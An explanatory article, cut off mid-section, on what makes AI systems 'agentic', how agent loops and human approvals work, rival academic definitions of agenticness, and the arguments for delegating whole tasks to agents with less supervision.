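# Agentic AI systems: what "agenticness" means, why developers want it, and the dispute over minimal human input

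## What an agentic AI system does and where people come in

An agentic AI system, or agent, pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself, with limited human supervision. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help baking a good chocolate cake tonight. The agent works out the ingredients, finds shops that sell them and has everything delivered to the door with a printed recipe. It chooses these steps only in the sense that no programmer wrote down the sequence beforehand. Agenticness is the degree to which a system is agentic, and researchers disagree about what it consists of.

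Most current agents have a large language model at their core, the same kind of program that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. To build an agent, engineers wrap the model in an ordinary program, called a harness, that can do those things. They also give the model a list of tools, which are named operations such as running a command, reading a file or searching the web.

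*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and tool descriptions, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to carry out one operation. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, so that the next reply takes the result into account. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call, and control then returns to the user.

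The growing prompt serves as the agent's working memory, and it has a maximum size. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, so a long task can fill the prompt, and the harness then replaces the older material with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's coding agent Claude Code, the summary may leave out specific instructions from early in the conversation. If a user wrote "leave the payments code alone" at the start of a long job, the prompt may no longer contain that sentence. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness inserts again with every request.

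### One bug, from request to repair

The same guide illustrates the loop with a small job, in which a programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Tests here are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should, and auth.ts is the file with the suspect code.

1. The model calls for the tests to run. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures.
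2. The model asks to read two files, the code and its tests, and the harness returns their contents.
3. The model issues an edit to auth.ts and calls for the tests again. This time all three pass.
4. The model replies with text alone, reporting that it has fixed the bug and that the tests pass. There is no tool call in the reply, so the loop ends.

The programmer typed one sentence. With a chatbot, even one running on the same model, she would have had to run the tests herself, copy the error message and any code that seemed relevant into the chat window, read the suggested correction, paste it into the file and run the tests again. If a test still failed, she would have had to repeat the process with the new error. In effect, she would be doing the harness's job. This is tedious, but no suggestion takes effect until she pastes it in, so she always has the chance to read it first. An agent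 does these steps for her, so she loses that chance unless someone designs the system to include it.

### Five kinds of human input

There are five points in this example at which a person can contribute something.

**Setting the goal** comes first, and the instruction can be ambiguous. "Fix the failing tests" leaves open whether the code is wrong or the tests are out of date. In Anthropic's example, the model edited the code, which was presumably what the programmer wanted, though she hadn't specified it. Setting the goal also includes setting limits. A user of Anthropic's software can cap the number of passes through the loop, and a cap of two would have stopped this job before the edit. She can also cap spending. Anthropic suggests this as a sensible default for agents in regular use, since a request like "improve this codebase" has no natural end.

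A person may also come in by **answering a question** from the agent. Bolin notes that the agent may end its work with a follow-up question instead of a report of success. In the example, the model could have asked which of the two files reflected the intended behaviour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 500,000 stretches of work in Claude Code. The agent's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%) and asking for missing passwords or access (12%). These percentages are rough because Claude sorted the cases into categories. The agent asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is encouraging, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

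**Approving an action** means that the harness holds a tool call until a person says yes. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* separates this from answering questions, where the person supplies information rather than just consenting to an action the model has already chosen. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode in which the agent asks before editing files or running commands. In that mode, the bug fix would have paused three times, for two test runs and one edit. If the person refuses, the harness passes the rejection to the model, which typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue.

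**Watching and interrupting** lets the agent proceed unless a person steps in, whereas approval makes it wait for her permission. In Claude Code, she can press a key to cancel the current operation or type a correction, which the model receives before its next step. Anthropic found that people interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Someone has to be present to interrupt, which is easy for a typical stretch of uninterrupted work but harder for the longest ones. In early 2026, the median stretch in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

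**Reviewing the result** comes last. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or changed on the user's machine. A programmer who reads only the agent's message that "All three tests pass" has not checked whether the repair is a good one. Software teams often review code through a pull request, in which somebody proposes a change and others must accept it before it joins the shared code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that where a team requires such approvals, the person who asked GitHub's agent for a change cannot supply the required approval, so a second person has to review it.

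### What "minimal human input" can mean

A developer who promises an agent that needs minimal human input might have removed any of these five things, and they do not substitute for one another. A programmer who turns off permission prompts but reads every changed line will catch mistakes late, though still before they reach anyone else. If she approves every command but never reads the finished code, she may approve a series of steps that each look harmless but together produce a bad repair. An agent that cannot ask questions has to guess where its instructions have gaps, and a reviewer may not notice the guesses.

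It also matters whether an action can be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the programmer can review the edits later and reverse a bad one with little loss. According to Anthropic's documentation, this protection covers only the user's own files, not changes to a remote database or the release of new software to customers. Reviewing those actions afterwards is too late to prevent the damage.

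People who use agents heavily seem to approve less and interrupt more. In Anthropic's data, newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of work stretches that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent rather than a loss of interest. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

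A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt from a person led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The study excluded sessions that ran with no person taking part, which made up a substantial share of activity.

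That omission matters because people can also hand over the choice of what to do. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes how a user can hand over the work one piece at a time. She can first hand off the checking by writing down how the agent should verify a result. Next she can leave the decision to stop to a second model, which tests whether the work meets her stated condition and sends the agent back if it does not. She can then set the job to start on a schedule, and finally hand off the prompt itself. In the guide's example, an agent looks through a channel of user feedback every hour, finds the bug reports, fixes the bugs and replies to the people who reported them. A person wrote the standing instruction once, but nobody decided that any particular bug was worth fixing.

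Teams can also delegate some code review to an AI system. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting, off by default, that counts an approval from the company's AI reviewer toward the number a team requires, so the AI can supply an approval that previously had to come from a colleague.

### Developer, deployer and user

The programmer at the keyboard is one of three parties who shape what an agent does, which Shavit and colleagues call the model developer, the system deployer and the user. The model developer trains the model, which broadly determines what it can do and how it tends to behave. The deployer builds and runs the system around the model, including the standing instructions, the tools and the interface. The user starts a particular run and gives the agent a goal.

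One organisation can hold several of these roles, and several organisations can share one role. In the white paper's example of an assistant that schedules meetings, OpenAI is the model developer because it trained the model. OpenAI also ran the infrastructure that connected the model to its tools, while another company built the app on top, so the two share the role of deployer. The customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user. In the bug-fixing example, Anthropic is both model developer and deployer.

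The developer, the deployer and the user all affect how much human input there is. Whether an agent asks about an ambiguous request depends a good deal on training, and Anthropic trains its models to ask. The deployer chooses the default settings. In February 2026 Claude Code required approval of each action by default; in recent versions it starts in a mode where an automatic filter, rather than a person, reviews most actions and blocks the ones it classes as risky. The user can switch back to manual approval, but only if she knows the option exists.

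### An old idea and a current dispute

Software agents are older than language models. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) listed autonomy and goal-directed initiative among the properties of an agent. They also described "softbots" that issued commands to a computer and interpreted the results, much like the loop above. Those programs lacked general knowledge. Maes wrote in *Intelligent Software* that the commercial agents of the day typically just followed rules the user had written, such as forwarding every email that contained the word "meeting". Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contemporary Agent Technology* how language models changed this. Earlier agents ran on beliefs, goals and plans that programmers spelled out, whereas the new ones draw on what the model learned in training, which nobody can easily inspect.

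The argument over how much to delegate is nearly as old. Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated it at two conferences (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997). Shneiderman wanted software that people can predict and control, so that they are willing to take responsibility for what they do with it. Maes answered that people have more to keep track of than they can attend to, and must delegate once their workload passes a certain point.

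The field is now divided among four positions on how much autonomy AI systems should have. Advocates of delegation want agents to take over whole tasks, because a person who has to attend to every step gains little. Opponents of full autonomy argue that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Supporters of tool AI want highly capable systems that answer, predict or recommend and leave every action to a person. Others would set the degree of autonomy task by task, according to what could go wrong.

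Much of their disagreement is about whether requiring a person to approve each action prevents harm, whether agents left to work alone do what people intended, and who is accountable when an agent causes harm.

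## How "agenticness" is defined, and what the definitions disagree about

People in the argument about autonomy do not always mean the same thing by "agent". A thermostat is an agent under one traditional textbook definition, while a program that repairs code alone all night is not "agentic AI" under some official ones. Most recent authors treat agenticness as a matter of degree, so they don't have to draw a line between agents and everything else, but they still have to decide what makes a system more agentic.

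### OpenAI's four components

Shavit and colleagues define agenticness as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", and divide it into four components.

- **Goal complexity** covers how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A program that correctly answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts questions into "law" and "programming". Speed, reliability and safety can be part of the goal, so repairing a bug within a minute is a more complex goal than repairing it eventually.
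- **Environmental complexity** concerns the settings in which the system can succeed: how many subject areas and interested parties they involve, how long the work lasts, and how many outside tools it takes. An expert player of any board game has more of it than an expert player of chess alone.
- **Adaptability** is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than an automated service that follows fixed rules, because they can deal with a request nobody has made before.
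- **Independent execution** is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than an ordinary car.

The white paper gives no rule for combining the components of agenticness, so two systems can be ranked only when one is at least as good as the other on every component. For example, it is not obvious whether a superb chess program is more or less agentic than a mediocre office assistant.

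Shavit and colleagues do not require an agentic system to be conscious, to have interests that matter morally, or to set its own goals. They generally have in mind systems that pursue goals people have chosen. The system also need not look or behave like a human, although they note that a humanlike manner may make people see it as more agentic than they otherwise would. It does not need a body either, and many purely digital systems are more agentic by this definition than most robots.

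They also separate agenticness from how general a system's abilities are. This is hard to reconcile with their account of goal complexity, which includes the range of goals a system can achieve.

### Agency as a reason for concern

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) chose the word "agency" in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* to dispute the view, held by some writers on technology, that designers control the behaviour of whatever they build. They wanted researchers to anticipate the harms of systems that nobody fully controls. They insist that calling a system agentic does not shift any responsibility from people to the machine.

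They name four characteristics that tend to increase agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
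- **Long-term planning:** how far its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, opens the papers, follows up their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would find and compile the papers itself. The researcher would not have to specify which papers are relevant, and Chan and colleagues point out that she may no longer be able to.

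The list draws partly on principal-agent theory, a branch of economics about what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) with different information and incentives. A principal who had to spell out every step would gain little by delegating. Underspecification is therefore a large part of why an agent is useful, and part of why it is hard to control.

Autonomy is not one of the four characteristics. Chan and colleagues think the word combines several things they want to keep separate, and that it corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Their example is factory robots, many of which run for long periods without an operator. Because the robots' actions stay within the factory and affect only the product, Chan and colleagues call them autonomous but without agency. Strictly, if agency is a matter of degree, such a robot should get a low score rather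 than none, since it does act without a person in between. Still, the example shows that a machine can run without an operator and have nothing to work out for itself, as when a robot repeats the same weld.

### Levels and profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science, including OpenAI's. They settled on four properties (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) and graded each from 0 to 5.

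One autonomy scale adapts the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At level A.0, the system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.2, it handles a range of tasks while a person stays engaged and ready to take over. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at A.4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances. At A.5, it operates without any oversight or control.

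Efficacy is the system's power to change things, which depends on how much it can do and where. A program that recommends share trades has less efficacy than one that executes them, even if both pick the same shares. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated, "mediated" and physical environments. In a mediated environment, a person must interpret, decide or act before anything happens in the world. A system with minor powers in a physical environment gets the same rating, E.3, as one with intermediate powers in a mediated environment.

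Goal complexity is lowest when a system pursues a single goal directly. It is higher when the system must balance several goals and break them into subgoals, and highest when the system generates its own goals, a level that Shavit and colleagues set aside. Generality ranges from one task, such as a single game, to every kind of thinking that people do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems, all of them now fairly old:

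| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, although AlphaGo can affect nothing beyond a game of Go. The driverless car has the highest autonomy and efficacy, but it is less general than either language model. A single score for each system would hide these differences. Some other definitions do use a single scale. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) uses one with five levels, and others name each level after the user's remaining role.

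### A stricter test: would it have acted differently?

These schemes all assume that the system has goals in some sense, which Shavit and colleagues state explicitly. An older line of work examines what would justify that assumption.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, which means treating something as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do whatever they make sensible. Someone playing against a chess program does this when she assumes that it "wants" to win and "sees" the threat to its queen. She doesn't need to know how the program works. Dennett thought this description was justified if its predictions were good and hard to get in a simpler way.

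Such descriptions apply too easily. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, describing it as trying to stop the water will predict its behaviour perfectly.

The rock example comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a test that excludes the rock. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would not adapt to a wider pipe. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

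Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way the rest of the time. If it heads right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

while heading left gives 0.30. It heads right. Now suppose that the experimenter changes the odds, so that the cheese is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change from repeated trials will head left. It should also switch if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse reaches its intended square only a quarter of the time.

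Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this procedure into an algorithm that identifies a system's decisions and objectives from experimental data. They prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under some fairly strong assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

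#### The thermostat

In traditional AI, an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Agents That Matter* that a thermostat meets this definition. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, it switches on the heater. The intentional stance also works to some extent, since we can predict this behavior by saying that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is colder. But the wiring diagram gives the same prediction with no more effort, so talk of beliefs adds very little.

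To apply the causal test, suppose someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat detects 17 degrees and switches the device on. The room falls to 16, and the thermostat leaves it on. Its rule has not changed even though its actions now have the opposite effect, so by this test it is not an agent.

Kenton and colleagues then widen the boundary to include the thermostat's designers. Had the designers known that the device it controlled would cool the room, they would presumably have made the thermostat switch the device on when the room was too warm. The thermostat together with its design process does adapt, so it counts as an agent. Similarly, they say that when a program is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, the finished policy is generally not an agent because it no longer changes, but the training process is. They conclude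 that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

Language-model agents are harder to classify. The model's internal settings normally stay fixed while it works, just as the thermostat's rule does. But if a programmer tells it that the "delete" command now only archives files, it may well act differently from then on. That looks more like the human case, since Kenton and colleagues observe that it is easy to explain to people in ordinary language that an action has new consequences. A sceptic could reply that training had already fixed how the model would respond to such a message, so its policy never changed. Whether it changed seems to depend on what one counts as the policy.

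Some work on current systems uses the causal test anyway. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on it to define "functional agency", which concerns what a system does and leaves open what, if anything, it experiences. Kenton and colleagues' rough statement of the test doesn't mention supervision or permission, so a mouse that needed a researcher's approval for each step could still pass.

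### One model, two permission settings

One example shows the difference between these schemes most clearly. Suppose the programmer who asked her agent to fix the failing tests has it do the job twice, with the same model, tools and files. In the manual run, the harness waits for her approval before carrying out each command or edit. In the automatic run, it carries them out immediately. The table shows how the published definitions apply to the change from manual to automatic.

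| Scheme | What stays the same | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability | Independent execution, on one reading |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, goal-directedness, long-term planning | Directness of impact rises |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity, generality | Autonomy rises from about A.2 to A.3 or A.4; efficacy from about E.3 to E.4 |
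| Kenton and colleagues | Whether the system is an agent | Nothing |

Chan and colleagues' scheme gives the clearest result. The bug is the same and the programmer's instruction is just as vague, but the model now changes the file itself, with no person in between.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels take more judgement to apply. In the manual run the programmer must stay engaged, which fits A.2. In the automatic run the agent does most or all of the job alone. The environment counts as mediated only in the manual run, because of her approvals. They describe their third kind of environment, the physical, in terms of tangible objects, so software that changes real files doesn't clearly fit there either. E.4 is therefore only the nearest fit for the automatic run.

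Shavit and colleagues define independent execution as how far the system *can* reliably reach its goals with little supervision. If "the system" means the model and its tools, it could do the job alone in both runs, so its score is the same. If "the system" also includes the approval steps, the manual version cannot finish without her, so its score is lower. The white paper's wording allows either reading.

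If the programmer instead keeps manual approval but switches to a much better model, the system can achieve more complex goals and adapt better to surprises. Its impact is no more direct than before.

Some of these scores measure what a system can do, and others measure what people let it do. A system can score high on one kind and low on the other. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that a large, state-of-the-art model used only to generate text has no agency, whereas a smaller, older model is highly agentic if it runs in a loop with permission to change a database. Making a system more capable usually takes a better model or better tools, but expanding its permissions can take one click. If a developer reported only that its product had become "more agentic", a customer could not tell whether the model had improved or the developer had removed a human check.

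A few authors have proposed separate terms for a system's ability and its authority. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) describes a pair from a nonprofit advocacy group: "agenticity", which is OpenAI's notion of ability, and "agentiality", which is how far the system is actually authorized to represent its user. The distinction is useful, though the words are awkward and easy to confuse.

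### Does removing people count as progress?

If limited supervision is part of what "agentic" means, then a developer who takes people out of the process seems to make the product more agentic by definition, even if it works no better. Such wording is common. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed existing definitions and found that several treat a system as more agentic when it requires less supervision from its user. Osmond and Jego combined the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI, into one definition, which includes the phrase "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set". *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the summary of the OECD's study *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), describes agentic AI as designed "to function with minimal human supervision".

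The charge mostly fails against Shavit and colleagues' definition, though, because independent execution requires the system to achieve its goals *reliably*. If the programmer's approvals had been catching one bad edit in ten, turning them off would let those edits through and make the agent fail more often. That would not show that it can work alone. An accurate measurement would give it a poor score both with and without the approvals. A higher score requires the ability to work reliably without her, which the developer has to demonstrate.

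The charge is fairer against Chan and colleagues' directness of impact and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels, because turning off approvals raises a system's score on both even if the system works no better. But neither paper uses its terms as praise. Chan and colleagues expect more agency to bring new harms. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that full autonomy "is not a desirable goal" unless the system's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned, and its capabilities are significantly limited. Even Shavit and colleagues, who think that more agentic systems can be more useful, decline to claim that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

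Under these definitions, a system with fewer people around it is more agentic. Calling that progress is a further claim, which people make when they treat agenticness as something to maximise. The white paper comes close to this when it predicts that the field will "continue to progress" along each component. The word "progress" is harmless for three of the components but ambiguous for independent execution, where it could mean that agents need less help or only that they get less.

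Shavit and colleagues count well-timed clarifying questions among the possible benefits of agenticness, since an assistant that asks what its user wants may serve her better than a screen full of settings. But each question also requires human input, so a tester who scored agents by how seldom they involved a person would give a lower score to an agent that asked than to one that guessed.

Autonomy can also be defined without reference to human supervision. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe an agent as lacking autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, notes that several recent authors still rely on this account. In this sense, an agent that finds its own way around an unfamiliar program is fairly autonomous even if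 a person approves every command, and removing the approvals would not make it more autonomous. The factory robot, which follows its designer's routine, has hardly any autonomy in this sense, though Chan and colleagues call it highly autonomous. Two people could therefore argue about "autonomous AI" without noticing that one means independence from the designer and the other means independence from the supervisor.

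Osmond and Jego reject the idea that autonomy comes in degrees. They think putting a model in an agent loop creates a different kind of system, and that regulators miss this when they place chatbots and agents on one scale. They are right that the loop matters, and it is easy to check whether software has one. But they also describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a call. A harness can require confirmation for every call, for none, or only for those that delete something. So supervision comes in degrees even if the loop is all or nothing, and most of the dispute about minimal human input is about supervision.

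### What a vague word costs

Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" could become a "noise term", open to abuse and misuse. Bent thinks this has happened. At one recent AI conference, one paper used "agents" for a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions, and another used it for programs that learn games such as hide and seek by reinforcement learning. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, call one common industry usage "watered down" because it applies "multi-agent system" to what is often a large program divided into parts. They follow business practice and define agentic AI as a way of delivering software that carries out several steps of work inside a company. They accept that this definition excludes a robot exploring the deep sea by itself.

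Bent's remedy is to set a minimum standard for agents and then profile the systems that meet it. An agent must have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and track the state of its surroundings. Simple chatbots and classifiers don't meet this standard. Each system that does gets a rating on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, consistency over time, learning and autonomy. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner qualifies as an agent, with intermediate autonomy and almost no ability to learn.

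Bent considers several objections, including that strict boundaries could exclude valuable research and that nobody can impose vocabulary on so large a field. Bent replies that researchers can adopt the scheme voluntarily where it helps. That seems reasonable, although it also adds one more definition to the field. Kapoor and colleagues declined to write a new one because there were already so many.

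Bent sees much of the damage from differing definitions in testing. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) rest on their makers' differing, unstated ideas of what an agent is, so results from different benchmarks may be hard to compare. This is plausible, but Bent shows only that the definitions differ, not that this caused a particular evaluation to go wrong. Kapoor and colleagues found pervasive problems in reproducing agent results, some of which inflated accuracy. They blame a lack of standard evaluation practices, which a better definition of "agent" would not fix by itself.

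Buyers face similar difficulties. *Lost in Definition* (2026), a brief by Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares how leading firms describe AI agents. The descriptions vary on whether an agent needs a language model, memory, planning, learning, collaboration or perception. Autonomy is the only feature they share, and the firms disagree on what it involves. OpenAI and IBM exclude chatbots, whereas the consultancy McKinsey suggests that a customer-service chatbot is a rudimentary agent. If a defence ministry asks only for "agentic capabilities", a vendor could supply a chatbot marketed as an agent, or a system with far more freedom to act than the buyer realised. The brief presents these as risks, not as things that have already happened. It recommends that buyers specify in the contract what each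 system may start by itself and what needs a person's approval, and that they record who answers for the outcome.

The choice of definition may matter most in law. Osmond and Jego examined eleven legal and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Several of the working definitions have an odd scope. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reserves the term for systems that coordinate several agents, as does a European Commission report. The OECD likewise separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI", which it generally takes to mean several agents working together. A single agent with the power to empty a bank account would not count as agentic AI under these definitions. The G7 group of large economies directs its principles at the most advanced models, which could leave out a small, old model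 with access to a database.

Osmond and Jego also object that regulators describe systems as "reasoning" and "deciding" when a language model only predicts text. This objection is less convincing, because someone who takes the intentional stance can accept their account of the mechanism and still find "it decided to delete the file" the most useful description of what happened. Their practical advice does not depend on this objection. They want rules about things an inspector can check, such as which tools an agent can call and what data it can access.

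American legislators have begun to write bills about agents. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News in *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes a House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler that would create new security standards for companies. What a registry covered would depend on how it defined an agent. It would include the customer-service chatbot under McKinsey's usage, while under Bent's it would exclude a simple chatbot but include the vacuum cleaner. Under a rule modelled on the OECD's "agentic AI", it would exclude the programmer's bug-fixing agent in both of its settings.

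## The case for delegating whole tasks to AI

Developers want agents that need little human input mainly because human attention is scarce. Faster software does not give people more time to read, decide and approve. Pattie Maes made this argument in 1997, when software agents could do little more than follow simple rules. An agent built on a language model can take on a job that would fill a skilled person's day, so users now have far more to gain by delegating it.

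### What the user gains

Shavit and colleagues describe several ways a more agentic system may be more useful than a less agentic one, if its makers design it safely.

An agent can give better answers because it can check and revise them. A model that searches the web, reads the results and changes its query can answer questions about events after its training ended. In programming, an agent can run the tests and try again if its first fix fails.

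The system can also save users time on tasks they already know how to do, such as writing and testing code. It may even do work they couldn't do themselves. Shavit and colleagues mention specialised coding. The owner of a small shop, for instance, might get stock-tracking software without learning to program.

Finally, one person can get much more done. A program that only classifies X-ray images makes a radiologist slightly faster, but one that also compiled the report and asked patients basic follow-up questions would let her see many more of them.

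Only some of these benefits depend on taking people out of the process. A model can search the web and revise its answer while a person approves every query, although the work will be slow. Running a large number of agents does depend on it, because one person cannot closely supervise them all.

### The arithmetic of attention

Some made-up but plausible figures show how quickly supervision adds up. Suppose a task takes a person 480 minutes, a full working day. If she delegates it to an agent, she spends 10 minutes giving instructions and 30 minutes reviewing the result, for a total of 40 minutes. If she also has to approve 100 actions along the way, at a minute each, the total rises to 140 minutes.

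| Minutes of her attention | With approvals | Without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10 | 10 |
| Approvals | 100 | 0 |
| Final review | 30 | 30 |
| **One task** | **140** | **40** |
| **Ten tasks** | **1,400** | **400** |

The approvals are manageable for a single task, since she still saves 340 minutes. If she runs ten agents at once, the approvals bring the total to almost three working days, whereas without them it fits into one.

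The table probably understates the burden of approvals, because the requests come at different times during a task. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A user who can leave the agent alone can spend those 40 minutes on something else. If a permission prompt may appear at any moment, she has to stay nearby and keep returning to a job she had stopped thinking about.

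The table also leaves out failed work. Suppose that the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and that whenever it fails, she notices and does the whole task herself. Without approvals, the average cost of a task is then

40 + (1 − *p*) × 480 minutes.

This is less than 480 whenever *p* is above 1/12, or about 8%. An agent that fails half the time would still cut her average from 480 minutes to 280. With approvals, assuming they don't affect the chance of success, the agent has to succeed at least 29% of the time to be worth using. So even an unreliable agent can be useful as long as its failures are obvious and harmless, which helps explain why people adopt agents they don't fully trust.

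Running ten agents in a day requires much more reliability. The ten jobs take 400 minutes, which leaves only 80, and redoing one failed job herself takes 480. The agents would have to succeed about 98% of the time for the average total to fit into the day. If she instead sent each failed job back to an agent, at 40 minutes per attempt, a success rate of about 83% would be enough, assuming every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

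Long jobs are hard to do reliably. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent may need to take many correct actions in a row, so rare errors can compound. If each of 100 actions has a 99% chance of being right and any error ruins the job, the job succeeds only 37% of the time. Agents do better when they can detect and repair their own errors, so this ability matters a great deal for delegation.

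The calculation also leaves out harm. She may miss a bad result in her final review, and some actions do their damage before the review begins. Dropping the approvals saves 100 minutes per task, so it is worthwhile only if they would have prevented less than 100 minutes' worth of harm per task on average. If they would have stopped one accident in every hundred tasks, dropping them breaks even when each accident does 10,000 minutes' worth of harm, or about 21 working days. Spoiling a draft does far less harm than that, but deleting a customer database could easily do more.

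Who bears the loss also matters. The user saves the 100 minutes, but if her agent deletes the database, much of the loss may fall on the customers. A user who counts only her own time and money will therefore drop approvals in cases where keeping them would be better for her and the customers combined.

### Why agents might beat tools twice

The writer Gwern Branwen makes a broader argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which challenges the proposal to build tool AI, meaning systems that leave every action to people. Gwern thinks agents will be better than such tools at getting things done and will also become more intelligent.

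#### Acting without waiting

The argument about getting things done starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed.

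The same thing happens in the example above if the agent itself needs 60 minutes of computing time, so that the job takes 200 minutes with approvals and 100 without. A model ten times as fast would reduce these to 146 and 46. Both versions of the job become 54 minutes shorter, but the one with approvals now takes more than three times as long as the other, up from twice as long. As models get faster, the person giving approvals accounts for a larger share of the total time, and removing her becomes more attractive. Gwern expects that firms will sometimes replace her with an AI that is worse in other respects, just because it is cheaper or quicker.

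Human involvement may even make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games by about 2007, and people now help mostly by preparing openings.

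This is good evidence about chess, where the rules never change and everybody can see who won. Gwern's other example, aviation, is weaker. Human error now causes most airline accidents, and Gwern doubts that pilots make flying safer overall. But accident records don't include the crashes that pilots prevented.

#### Choosing what to compute, look up and try

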